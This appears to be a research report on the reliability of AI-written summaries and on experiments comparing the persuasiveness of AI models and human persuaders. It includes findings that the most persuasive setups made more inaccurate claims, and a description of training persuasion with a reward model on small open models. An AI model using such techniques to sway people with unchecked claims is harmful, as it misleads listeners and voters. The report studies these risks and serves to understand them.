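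The two tests do not show how much assistants improved between 2025 and 2026. Each of NPR's questions contained a trap, and NPR mainly tested whether the chatbot noticed it. A chatbot could reject a false story and still get a date wrong or cite the wrong page.

### Summaries of medical and scientific research

A summary of research can mislead even when all its numbers are correct. Suppose that in a study of 120 students, those who slept eight hours remembered more words the next day than those who slept five. A summary that says "sleep improves memory" leaves out who was studied, what they were tested on and how long they slept. A reader might apply it to a grandparent with dementia, though the study provides no evidence about such people.

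Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared models' summaries of scientific abstracts and articles with the original texts and with digests by experts. According to *LLM or Human?*, they found that models tended to exaggerate claims and generalise too far. Tang and colleagues found that some summaries of medical evidence overstated the results and others made them ambiguous.

Checking a summary one claim at a time may not catch claims that go further than the study. Someone who looks for support for "sleep improves memory" will find a study in which more sleep went with better memory, and may mark the claim as correct. The checker also has to ask whether the claim covers more people or situations than the study did.

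In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) tested how well models summarise clinical trials. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised the public records of 200 completed trials, most of them in cancer. For each trial, each model wrote one summary for doctors, one for patients and one for insurers and others who pay for treatment, making 1,800 in total. Williams told the models to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data rather than fill it in.

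One person then rated a sample of 51 on six qualities, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Avoiding unsupported claims had the lowest average, 1.55. Numerical accuracy averaged 2.29, and conveying statistical claims averaged 2.73.

An average of 1.55 means that between 45% and 73% of the 51 summaries contained what the annotator considered a clear violation, even though the models had explicit instructions to avoid it. If no summary scored 3, then 23 scored 1, which gives the lower figure. If none scored 2, then 37 scored 1, which gives the higher one.

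This rate is high, but there are reasons for caution. The study used only one annotator, so we can't tell whether a second would have agreed. Some of the unsupported claims may have been harmless background. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were well behind the best models by the time the study appeared. Skilled medical writers normally do this work, but the study didn't compare the models with them.

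Williams also gave the models abstracts of related research papers as background. On an automatic measure, the share of sentences that the trial record supported rose by only 1.3 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant because there were so many summaries, but too small to make much difference to a reader.

Williams cites a study with a far lower error rate. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from clinical summaries, and 1.47% of the sentences contained invented material. The clinicians classed 44% of these errors as major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or care.

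Part of the difference arises because Asgari and colleagues measured errors per sentence, while Williams scored whole summaries. Asgari and colleagues found major errors in about 0.65% of sentences. If a summary has 20 sentences and errors occur independently, the chance that it contains at least one major error is 1 − 0.9935²⁰, or about 12%. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that more than 99% of its system's sentences are free of major errors, even though about one summary in eight contains one.

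### Why a low error rate can still be too high

The same arithmetic applies to people who read many summaries. Suppose that 2% of a model's summaries contain a serious error and a manager reads 50 of them in a month. The chance that all 50 are sound is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one serious error is about 64%. At an error rate of 3%, roughly the share of the models' discharge summaries that reviewers rejected in the Dutch hospital study, that chance rises to 78%. The error rate would have to be about one in a thousand to bring the chance down to 5%.

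The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster in one kind of document, such as long contracts with many amendments, the manager is more likely to have a month without errors, but a month with several such contracts could bring several errors. Clustering can also help, because someone who knows which documents are often summarised wrongly can read those in full.

A person who made serious errors in 2% of summaries would produce the same 64%, so the figure is a reason to check all summaries rather than to prefer those written by people. Spot checks are not enough when errors are rare. A manager who compares five of the 50 summaries with their sources has only about a 10% chance of finding an error. Comparing all 50 would catch most errors but use up much of the time the summaries were supposed to save, which is what ASIC's assessors worried about.

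Checking would be easier if models flagged uncertain answers. In the EBU and BBC's audit, the assistants declined to answer only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. The journalists often complained about the assistants' confident tone, and one wrote that Gemini had failed to give the simple and accurate answer "we don't know". In another case, two NASA astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of eight days. When asked why they had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that it had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film.

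Readers often don't plan to check AI summaries. In a BBC survey, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 10% of people in a 2026 international survey by the Reuters Institute used chatbots for news every week. Only 4% said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% is a share of all respondents, many of whom may never use chatbots for news, so the share among regular users is probably higher.

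### When a summary changes the reader's mind

A summary can also influence its readers without containing any errors. Suppose a hotel has 200 reviews, of which 150 praise the location and 50 complain about noise at night. A model writes, "Guests love the central location, though some mention noise." This is accurate, but "some" doesn't show that a quarter of the reviews complained, and a light sleeper may book a room they would have avoided after reading the reviews. Nobody asked the model to sell the room, whereas a shopping assistant's operator may want it to steer customers towards a product.

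Such shifts occur in practice. Journalists in the EBU and BBC's audit checked whether assistants had added opinions or value judgements to a broadcaster's reporting. According to the counts in the audit's appendix, they found significant problems in 141 of about 2,180 answers that used the broadcaster's content (6%), and smaller problems in another 14%. Some problems involved a single word. For example, ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", whereas the Spanish broadcaster's article had suggested that he lacked "preparation".

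In Williams's study, the 51 summaries scored an average of 2.71 out of 3 for balanced reporting of good and bad results, so between 8 and 15 of them lost marks. Williams takes this as a sign that the models tended to present trials favourably. A summary that plays down disappointing results could matter as much as a wrong number to a patient deciding whether to take a drug.

These shifts may also change what readers think. In *LLM or Human?*, 69 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom held doctorates, rated abstracts on qualities including clarity, conciseness and trust. The trust score combined several questions, including whether the abstract made them trust the research and expect it to be of high quality. Abstracts that a model had edited scored highest on trust, even though the research was the same in every version, so rewording alone seems to have made the work look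 more credible.

The model was told to write 150 to 200 words in short, direct sentences. A human editor with the same instructions might have done as well, so the experiment does not show that the model was especially good at this. The abstracts the model wrote from scratch scored lowest. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old, so a current one might do better at both tasks.

The participants could not reliably tell which abstracts a model had written or edited, although they were confident that they could. This makes it hard for readers to protect themselves by being more sceptical of text that they think a model has written. The participants did this to some extent, rating abstracts differently according to who they believed had written them, but they were often sceptical of the wrong abstracts.

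These ratings don't show whether a summary changes people's decisions. To find out, researchers could give one group the hotel's reviews and another a model's summary of them, and compare how many people in each group book a room. A third group would need a summary written by a person, because any summary of 200 reviews has to leave most of them out. If both summaries led to the same number of bookings, any difference from the group that read the reviews would be due to summarising itself rather than anything particular to the model.

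## Models against human persuaders

A summary can shift readers' views unintentionally. To compare models and people at deliberate persuasion, researchers ask both to change listeners' minds and measure how far the listeners' views move. Most comparisons in 2024 and 2025 found models and people about equally persuasive. A much larger set of experiments, published in June 2026, found models more persuasive than every group of people tested, including a group of elite debaters with four world champions.

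### Roughly level in 2024 and 2025

In April 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published an early comparison, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. They picked 28 topics on which few people have settled opinions, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims about each. For every claim, three people wrote an argument of about 250 words, knowing that the most persuasive writer would earn a bonus. Models wrote arguments of the same length. Other participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated their support again.

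Each generation of Claude changed readers' views more than the one before. The human arguments scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not statistically significant. Most readers' views moved by one point or not at all.

The human writers were not experts in persuasion, which made the test easier for the models. However, Anthropic averaged each model's results over four prompts, which made it harder, because some prompts worked better than others and a campaign would use only the best one. Readers also saw a single text and could not argue with it.

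*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) used live debates instead. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, randomly gave each participant a topic and an opponent (EPFL, *AI's new power of persuasion*). The opponent was a person or GPT-4, with or without personal information about the participant. The published study covered 900 people in the United States (Scimex, *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*). Without personal information, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent, according to press coverage quoted in a comment on Slashdot's *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates*. With basic demographic details from a survey, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive.

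It is unclear whether the personal details gave GPT-4 its edge. The researchers originally concluded that they did, because they had found that GPT-4 did significantly better with the details than without them (p = 0.04). In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report that this figure came from a calculation error and that the correct value is 0.07. They put the advantage from personal details at 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, so the true effect could be very large or nothing at all.

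The study still shows that GPT-4 with personal details beat people, but not that the details were the reason. In small samples, one version of a model can clearly beat people while another only ties with them, even if both are equally good. If the study split its debates equally among its four conditions, it had only 150 in each, since a debate between two people uses two participants.

#### Pooling the early studies

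*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, including the GPT-4 debates, with 17,422 participants in total. The studies used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between models and people divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The pooled difference was 0.02 in the models' favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be a lead of half a point, with an interval from about 1 point behind to about 2 points ahead.

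Even when the average difference is near zero, models can do much better or much worse than people in individual studies. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. They could not say with confidence what those differences were. The model, the topic and the format (a single message or a conversation) made no significant difference when analysed separately, but when they analysed all three together, models did about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages.

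That last result is fragile, because the analysis estimated six quantities from 12 data points. It also implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to reconcile with the steady improvement Anthropic found. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the analysis may fit noise.

The meta-analysis also reflects older systems. Its search for studies ended in May 2025, the newest model it included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and five of its 12 results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

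### How the 2026 experiments worked

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to give human persuaders the best possible chance against current models. The researchers were from the University of Oxford, Stanford, the London School of Economics and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The current version of the paper adds "in text-based dialogue" to the title. Three of its four studies measured attitudes. The fourth measured donations to charity, and the model outperformed the human persuaders there too.

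In the first three studies, each listener first rated a stance on British policy from 0 to 100. The rating was the average of their answers to three questions. The researchers' website then randomly assigned the listener a partner for a text chat. The partner was a model arguing for the stance, a person arguing for it, or, in the control group, ChatGPT-4o chatting about a neutral, non-political topic. The chat lasted two to ten turns, typically six turns over 14 minutes. Afterwards the listener rated the stance again.

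The researchers did not tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Human persuaders logged on during the same four-hour windows as the models, so both kinds of partner were available when a listener arrived. People online on a Tuesday morning may be easier or harder to persuade than people online on a Saturday night, so if the models and the human persuaders had worked at different times, differences between their audiences could have been mistaken for differences in their persuasiveness.

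Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted each comparison with the control group for the issue and for listeners' starting views. The control group also chatted, because answering the same question twice or typing to a stranger for 15 minutes might by itself shift people's ratings.

The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All were told to persuade by providing information, the approach that earlier research had found to work best.

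### The people the models faced

Hackenburg and colleagues started with ordinary online workers, then recruited progressively stronger opponents. The effects below are in percentage points, relative to the control group.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
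| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of live practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The selected laypeople were chosen through a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people held 9,475 conversations. The most persuasive advanced each round, and roughly the top tenth went on to face the models. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and included four world champions and 11 continental champions. The debaters voted for the policy stances they expected to argue best, and every other group then used the same ones. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

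In each of the three stronger groups, the best persuader won £1,000 and the next three won smaller prizes. Debaters and selected laypeople also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how their effect compared with the models'. This bonus averaged about £8.50 for the debaters.

The models moved listeners by about 12.9 points, 2.7 times as much as random laypeople did and about 1.6 times as much as the debaters did. All four leads in the table are far too large to be due to chance. The models also led on each of the ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Their lead was larger among listeners who initially disagreed with the stance, perhaps because those who already agreed had less room to move.

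The table is less informative about what makes a person persuasive, because several things change between rows. Selected laypeople had an effect 2.5 points larger than random ones, but they also earned twice as much per hour, practised for hours and could win far larger prizes. The canvassers had a smaller effect than the debaters despite their experience, though the difference may be due to chance. The canvassers had no paid research time or bonus for each conversation, and they were typing about policy, whereas they usually talk people into giving to charity.

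#### Whether any individual beat the models

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each person in the first two studies separately, because a group average could hide a few people who were as persuasive as the models. The most persuasive person was a debater with an effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the models in the same analysis.

These individual estimates are cautious. A typical debater had only about 18 conversations in the first study, so the method pulls extreme results towards the group's average in case they were due to luck. Without this adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates exceeded the models' at the usual threshold for significance. If everyone had equalled the models, about 16 would have done so by chance.

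Persuaders within each group also differed little in how persuasive they were. Across the groups, the estimated standard deviation between persuaders was only about 0.7 points, and for the debaters it was zero. If these estimates are right, a debater would have to be extraordinarily far above average to match the models, and a larger sample of debaters would be unlikely to include one. The estimates do not rule out exceptional persuaders of other kinds, such as the politicians at the top of Linch's scale.

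### Coaching the debaters

The models had an advantage that the table does not show. Their instructions drew on earlier research into which strategies work, while the debaters had held about five practice conversations without learning how persuasive they had been. In the second study, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, they could:

- chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions
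- reread their own conversations, marked with how far each listener had moved
- pick any moment in a conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims in each conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may have had no effect on how persuasive they were. The coached debaters moved listeners by 9.7 points, which was the largest effect of any human group but 4.1 points less than the models achieved.

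Measured study by study, the debaters trailed the models by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it. Only about half of that change came from the debaters improving, and the rest came from the models doing slightly worse in the second study than in the first. The 4.1 is not directly comparable with the 4.6 in the table, which pools the models' results over three studies.

Eight hours of training is little for people who have spent an average of nine years learning to debate. Chess players have had decades to study computers that beat them, and persuaders might also learn more with time. However, it would be hard to train people to write as much as the models do, as quickly. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the models produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held models to roughly human speed and length, the models and the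 coached debaters tied.

### Why earlier studies found a tie

A lead of 8.2 points over ordinary people is well above the interval that Hölbling and colleagues found, which had an upper end of *g* = 0.09. If listeners' ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the lead would equal a *g* of 0.33.

The models had improved by 2026, but the format had also changed. Anthropic gave people and models the same 250-word limit, and the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 studies in the meta-analysis used single messages of fewer than 200 words. In 2026 the models could write more than five times as much per reply as their opponents. Removing the length limit may therefore explain some of the models' shift from a tie to a clear lead.

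Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Anthropic found that newer models were more persuasive even when length was fixed. With similar limits on length, Claude 3 Opus was about as persuasive as amateur writers in 2024, and the restricted models of 2026 were about as persuasive as coached champions. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models also became better at arguing.

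### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the listeners to rate the same stances again. From the first three studies, 2,782 people did so, between five and ten months after their conversations. Most of the effect had gone:

| | Just after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| Models' lead | 5.6 | 1.5 |

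The models' remaining effect was statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points. Their lead over the human persuaders was also significant, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4 points. The human persuaders' effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, which normally leaves room to choose the analysis with the most striking result. They had less room here because they reused the preregistered analysis from the original studies and changed only the outcome measure. Not everyone came back, but people who had talked to a model were as likely to return as those who had talked to a person. The models' lead also held when the researchers allowed for differences between those who returned and those who did not.

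Participants in any experiment of this kind may report a change of mind because they think the researchers want one, a doubt Anthropic raised in 2024. The follow-up helps address this doubt. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that such politeness would not last for months. This is a good reason to think that some of the original effect was genuine, but it cannot show that all 12.9 points were, because politeness and ordinary forgetting would both produce a large drop.

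The models' effect showed no sign of fading faster than the human persuaders' effect. The models kept about 14% of their effect and the humans about 5%, though the human figure is so uncertain that the true shares could be equal. The researchers had considered whether the models' effect would fade faster because a listener facing long, rapid messages has less chance to think of objections, and opinions formed without much thought tend not to last.

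On these figures, a single conversation ten months before an election would still shift a voter's position by about 2 points on election day. Nobody knows whether weekly conversations would have a larger effect or whether listeners would tire of them.

### How far the result extends

The listeners were volunteers who earned about £12 an hour, and many took part several times. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the models also led among people in their first session, and in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups. This makes it less likely that the lead depends on experienced participants or on one type of person. But all the listeners had agreed to the conversation, and the researchers accept that people who would refuse might respond differently.

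Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, builds on this point in a commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026). He argues that people tend to resist persuasion to keep their views stable, and that they can choose whether to open themselves to it. Hackenburg and colleagues, like Simon, accept that attention is hard to get outside a paid experiment. But human persuaders need attention too, so this difficulty does not obviously favour either side.

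Listeners also did not know when they were talking to a machine, and might have discounted its arguments if they had known. The researchers cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Labelling a message is a milder test than telling people that their partner in a long conversation is a program, so the question is partly open.

The restriction to text is more serious. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing, and attentive listening over video did not make a persuader more effective. Those findings suggest that a face and a friendly manner add little, but they don't cover how speech would change each side's speed. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, a debater could say about 240 words in the time it took to write 54, while a model would need two minutes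 to speak a reply that it can write almost instantly. Since matching speed and length produced a tie in writing, the models' lead could shrink or disappear in a spoken conversation.

The website also blocked copying and pasting for everyone, and people could not type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues banned pasting to keep human persuaders from using AI-written text, and they acknowledge that the ban may have slowed people down. A professional who answers messages for a campaign would have a file of prepared answers. The debaters had been paid for eight hours of research and could have written long, well-sourced passages on each issue in advance. A rerun that let people paste in their own writing, but not a model's, would be a fairer test of what professionals can do.

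All ten issues concerned British policy, and the debaters had picked issues that suited them. The models led on all ten, so a few odd topics are unlikely to explain the result. It is not known whether the result would hold in another country or language, or on questions such as which candidate to vote for. Each listener also heard only one side. In an election or a courtroom an opponent gets to reply, and a model that persuades by making many claims might do worse against someone who can pick out the weak ones.

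The researchers acknowledge two further limits that they cannot answer. They did not test salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who may be better than debaters at persuading an individual. All the persuaders were also strangers to their listeners. Messages from friends can be unusually effective, and the models may not outperform a doctor or relative whom the listener already trusts.

Published commentators have mostly accepted the result but disagreed about its importance. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, called it definitive but noted that people can match models that researchers have restricted. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model in the experiments, and he worked on the company's 2024 study.

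No independent team appears to have repeated this work, so "definitive" is too strong a word for it. The models' effect was similar in all three studies, which used partly different models and different human opponents, but the same researchers ran all three on the same website with listeners from the same recruitment company. Other researchers can download the data and code to check the statistics, but they cannot read most of the conversations because the AI Security Institute does not release them. Many contain personal information, and someone could use conversations labelled with their results to train a more persuasive model. The researchers have published 24 examples.

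## What makes a model persuasive

In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told every model that argued about policy to persuade by giving information. They took this advice from an earlier study by several of the same researchers, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. To find out why some models change more minds than others, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The study had no human persuaders.

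### Size, training, prompts and personal details

As in the 2026 experiments, listeners rated a policy stance before and after a text conversation, which here lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the listener:

| Change | Gain (percentage points) | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
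| Newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing the best of 12 or more replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing the best of 12 or more replies, mostly commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 | 6.1 to 6.9 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but a few lines of instructions made more difference than a tenfold increase in size. On these figures, telling a model to use facts and evidence had as much effect as training it with nearly 30 times more computing power.

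Size had a clear effect among open models that the researchers had adapted for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models, whose developers use their own undisclosed methods, the effect was too weak to detect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted listeners' views by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although outsiders estimate that both are much larger. The March version was also more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which differed only in the training OpenAI gave it after the initial stage.

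Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of training aimed at persuasion. Having models imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no significant difference. Using a reward model, a second model trained on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply will shift the listener, worked better. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to persuade most. The researchers reported in the preprint that this raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. Many models of that size run on a laptop, so a group with few resources could build a capable persuader without relying on a company that might refuse to help. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to offer a real choice.

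Of the eight prompts, the one asking for facts and evidence worked best. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible worked better than two techniques that human campaigners use: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on questions and sympathetic listening. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these techniques may suit people better than machines. But in the 2026 experiments, human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

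Personal information added less than half a point on average and never more than one, whether the researchers put it in the prompt or used it in training. This helps explain the confusing results of the GPT-4 debates. If the effect is this small, a study with about 150 debates in each condition had almost no chance of measuring it.

An earlier American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that models were about equally persuasive with a generic message, a customised one and an interactive exchange. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation increased persuasion with both of the models they tested, and they attribute the different result partly to their study being far larger.

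The researchers also estimated that combining the best model, prompt, training and personal information could produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the estimated effect was 26.1 points.

### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and had a model with web search rate each one for accuracy. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate.

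The most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The combination estimated to be most persuasive made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which about seven (30%) were inaccurate. The average condition made 5.6 claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

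The false claims were not necessarily what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one large Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. However, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could hardly have detected an effect. Better evidence comes from the models that imitated successful conversations. Their accuracy improved by 4.9 points while their persuasiveness stayed the same. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims had no extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

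Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of supplying many facts. A model that has to produce 25 facts about bus subsidies may run out of well-documented ones and add less reliable claims. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

### Voters in three countries

Rand also worked on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, which appeared in *Nature* the same day. It tested whether models could change people's views of candidates during election seasons in the United States, Canada and Poland. In all three countries, a brief conversation moved voters towards the candidate they liked less. This happened even in the 2024 race between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, about whom most voters had firm opinions.

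The shift was larger on a less partisan question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points after they talked to a model that argued for it, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Nature Asia reports that the participants knew the model would try to persuade them, so the effect does not depend on hiding that aim.

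The models' persuasive power fell by more than half when Lin and colleagues stopped them from using facts and evidence. This is a stronger test than counting claims, because the researchers controlled what the models could do. But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object that banning facts may make a model generally worse at conversation. If a listener asks what a policy would cost and the model avoids the question, the listener doesn't get the figure and may also lose patience with the model.

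The models were also least accurate when they argued for right-wing positions, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The researchers had told the models to be truthful, so a campaign that gives the same instruction cannot assume that its model will follow it.

### Slowing the model down

If models are more persuasive than people because they supply more information, they should lose their advantage when they cannot supply more than a person can. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2026 by making some models write short replies and wait before sending them.

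Controlling the delay was easy, but the models did not keep to the length they were told. The researchers therefore reset each model's target daily so that its average would end up at the debaters' level:

target = (desired average − share of data collected × average so far) / (1 − share of data collected)

Suppose the desired average is 51 words and a model has averaged 55 over the first half of the conversations. Its target for the second half is (51 − 0.5 × 55) / 0.5, or 47 words.

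| Persuader | Words per reply | Delay (seconds) | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted models | 294 | Under 1 | About 37 | – |
| Restricted models | 55 | 92 | About 12 | −4.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | About 5 | −4.1 points |

The debaters' claim count is an estimate, based on the finding that coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%.

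The restricted models and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations lasted about six turns with or without the restrictions. Listeners rated the restricted models about 12 points lower for the strength of their arguments and for how much listeners learned from them. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and the restricted models seemed more human.

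Because listeners were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that writing long replies quickly makes models more persuasive. It doesn't show whether length or speed matters more, since both were changed together. A fast, long reply contains more information, but it may also give the listener less time to think of objections. Testing some models that write 294 words after a delay and others that write 55 words immediately would separate the effects of length and speed.

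### What 13 averages can show

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains most of the models' advantage. They divided the conversations from their first two studies into 13 conditions, such as elite debaters or a particular model, and compared the average number of claims in each with its persuasive effect. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions.

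That figure describes differences between averages, so it does not mean that claims account for 89% of why any one listener changed their mind. Listeners differ in knowledge, mood and stubbornness, and averaging over hundreds of conversations removes most of that variation.

Thirteen points are also too few to separate the effect of the number of claims from the effects of everything that tends to rise with it. In the conditions with the most claims, models wrote the replies, which were also the longest and fastest. The researchers addressed part of this problem with data from individual conversations, where the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. After they allowed for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a model or a person made no significant difference.

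The restricted models fit the explanation less well. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, went with a gain of 4.2 points. On the same logarithmic scale, going from the debaters' 5 or so claims to the restricted models' 12 should have added 3 or 4 points, but the two groups tied. The debaters' individual claims seem to have been more persuasive, perhaps because they chose or explained them better.

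It is also unclear why more claims would make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim might add a little, that a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a listener, or that people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, padding a case with trivial facts would work almost as well as improving it.

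### Whether winning by volume is outsmarting

Arguably, a model that persuades people by making many claims hasn't outsmarted them. Given the same time and space as a coached debater, a model makes more claims but is no more persuasive. Few people would say that a lawyer who won a case by burying the other side in paperwork had outsmarted them. Similarly, a listener who gives in to 37 claims they have no time to check may simply be overwhelmed.

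The opposite view is that producing 37 relevant claims is an intellectual feat. The model has to know them, find the ones that bear on what the listener has just said and put them into clear prose within a second. A chess computer that wins by examining more positions has still outplayed its opponent. Even the restricted models matched people who were about twice as persuasive as ordinary online workers.

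Both answers are reasonable because they rest on different meanings of "outsmarting people". The unrestricted models outsmarted people if that means changing more minds than people can, regardless of method. But there is little evidence that the models understood their listeners better, since personal details barely helped them and the debaters achieved as much with fewer claims.

### Why a model that makes errors can still persuade

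The 2026 experiments also suggest that listeners are poor at noticing errors, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues counted only accurate claims, the R² across the 13 conditions fell from 0.89 to 0.75, as one would expect if inaccurate claims also persuaded people.

Listeners also rated how much their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate, so accuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in the ratings. Listeners felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

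Poor summaries are weak evidence against persuasive ability. Suppose a model arguing for lower speed limits makes 30 claims and gets nine wrong. A listener with no sources to hand would take all 30 as fact. If the same model got nine out of 30 statements wrong when summarising a report, anyone who checked the summary against the report would reject it. When persuading, a model can also avoid topics it would get wrong, but a summary has to cover whatever the document contains.

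These results are correlations, because the researchers did not randomly decide which claims would be false. They also don't show that models need to make errors to be more persuasive than humans. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. These results don't cover experiments in which models set out to deceive people.

### Whether stronger models persuade more

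Chen and colleagues compared seven models on two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. In August 2025, four chatbots raised the share of people who supported the lower fees by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a campaign video. The video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots wrote about 600 words over seven turns, so the extra time may explain part of their lead.

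In November they tested three newer models and Grok 4, each with a plain instruction to persuade or with the prompt that had worked best in Britain. The figures are percentage-point changes in the share of people who took the model's side:

| Model | Both prompts | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
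| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The overall figures have margins of error of several points, but Claude also ranked first and Grok last on each issue. Claude had ranked first in August too.

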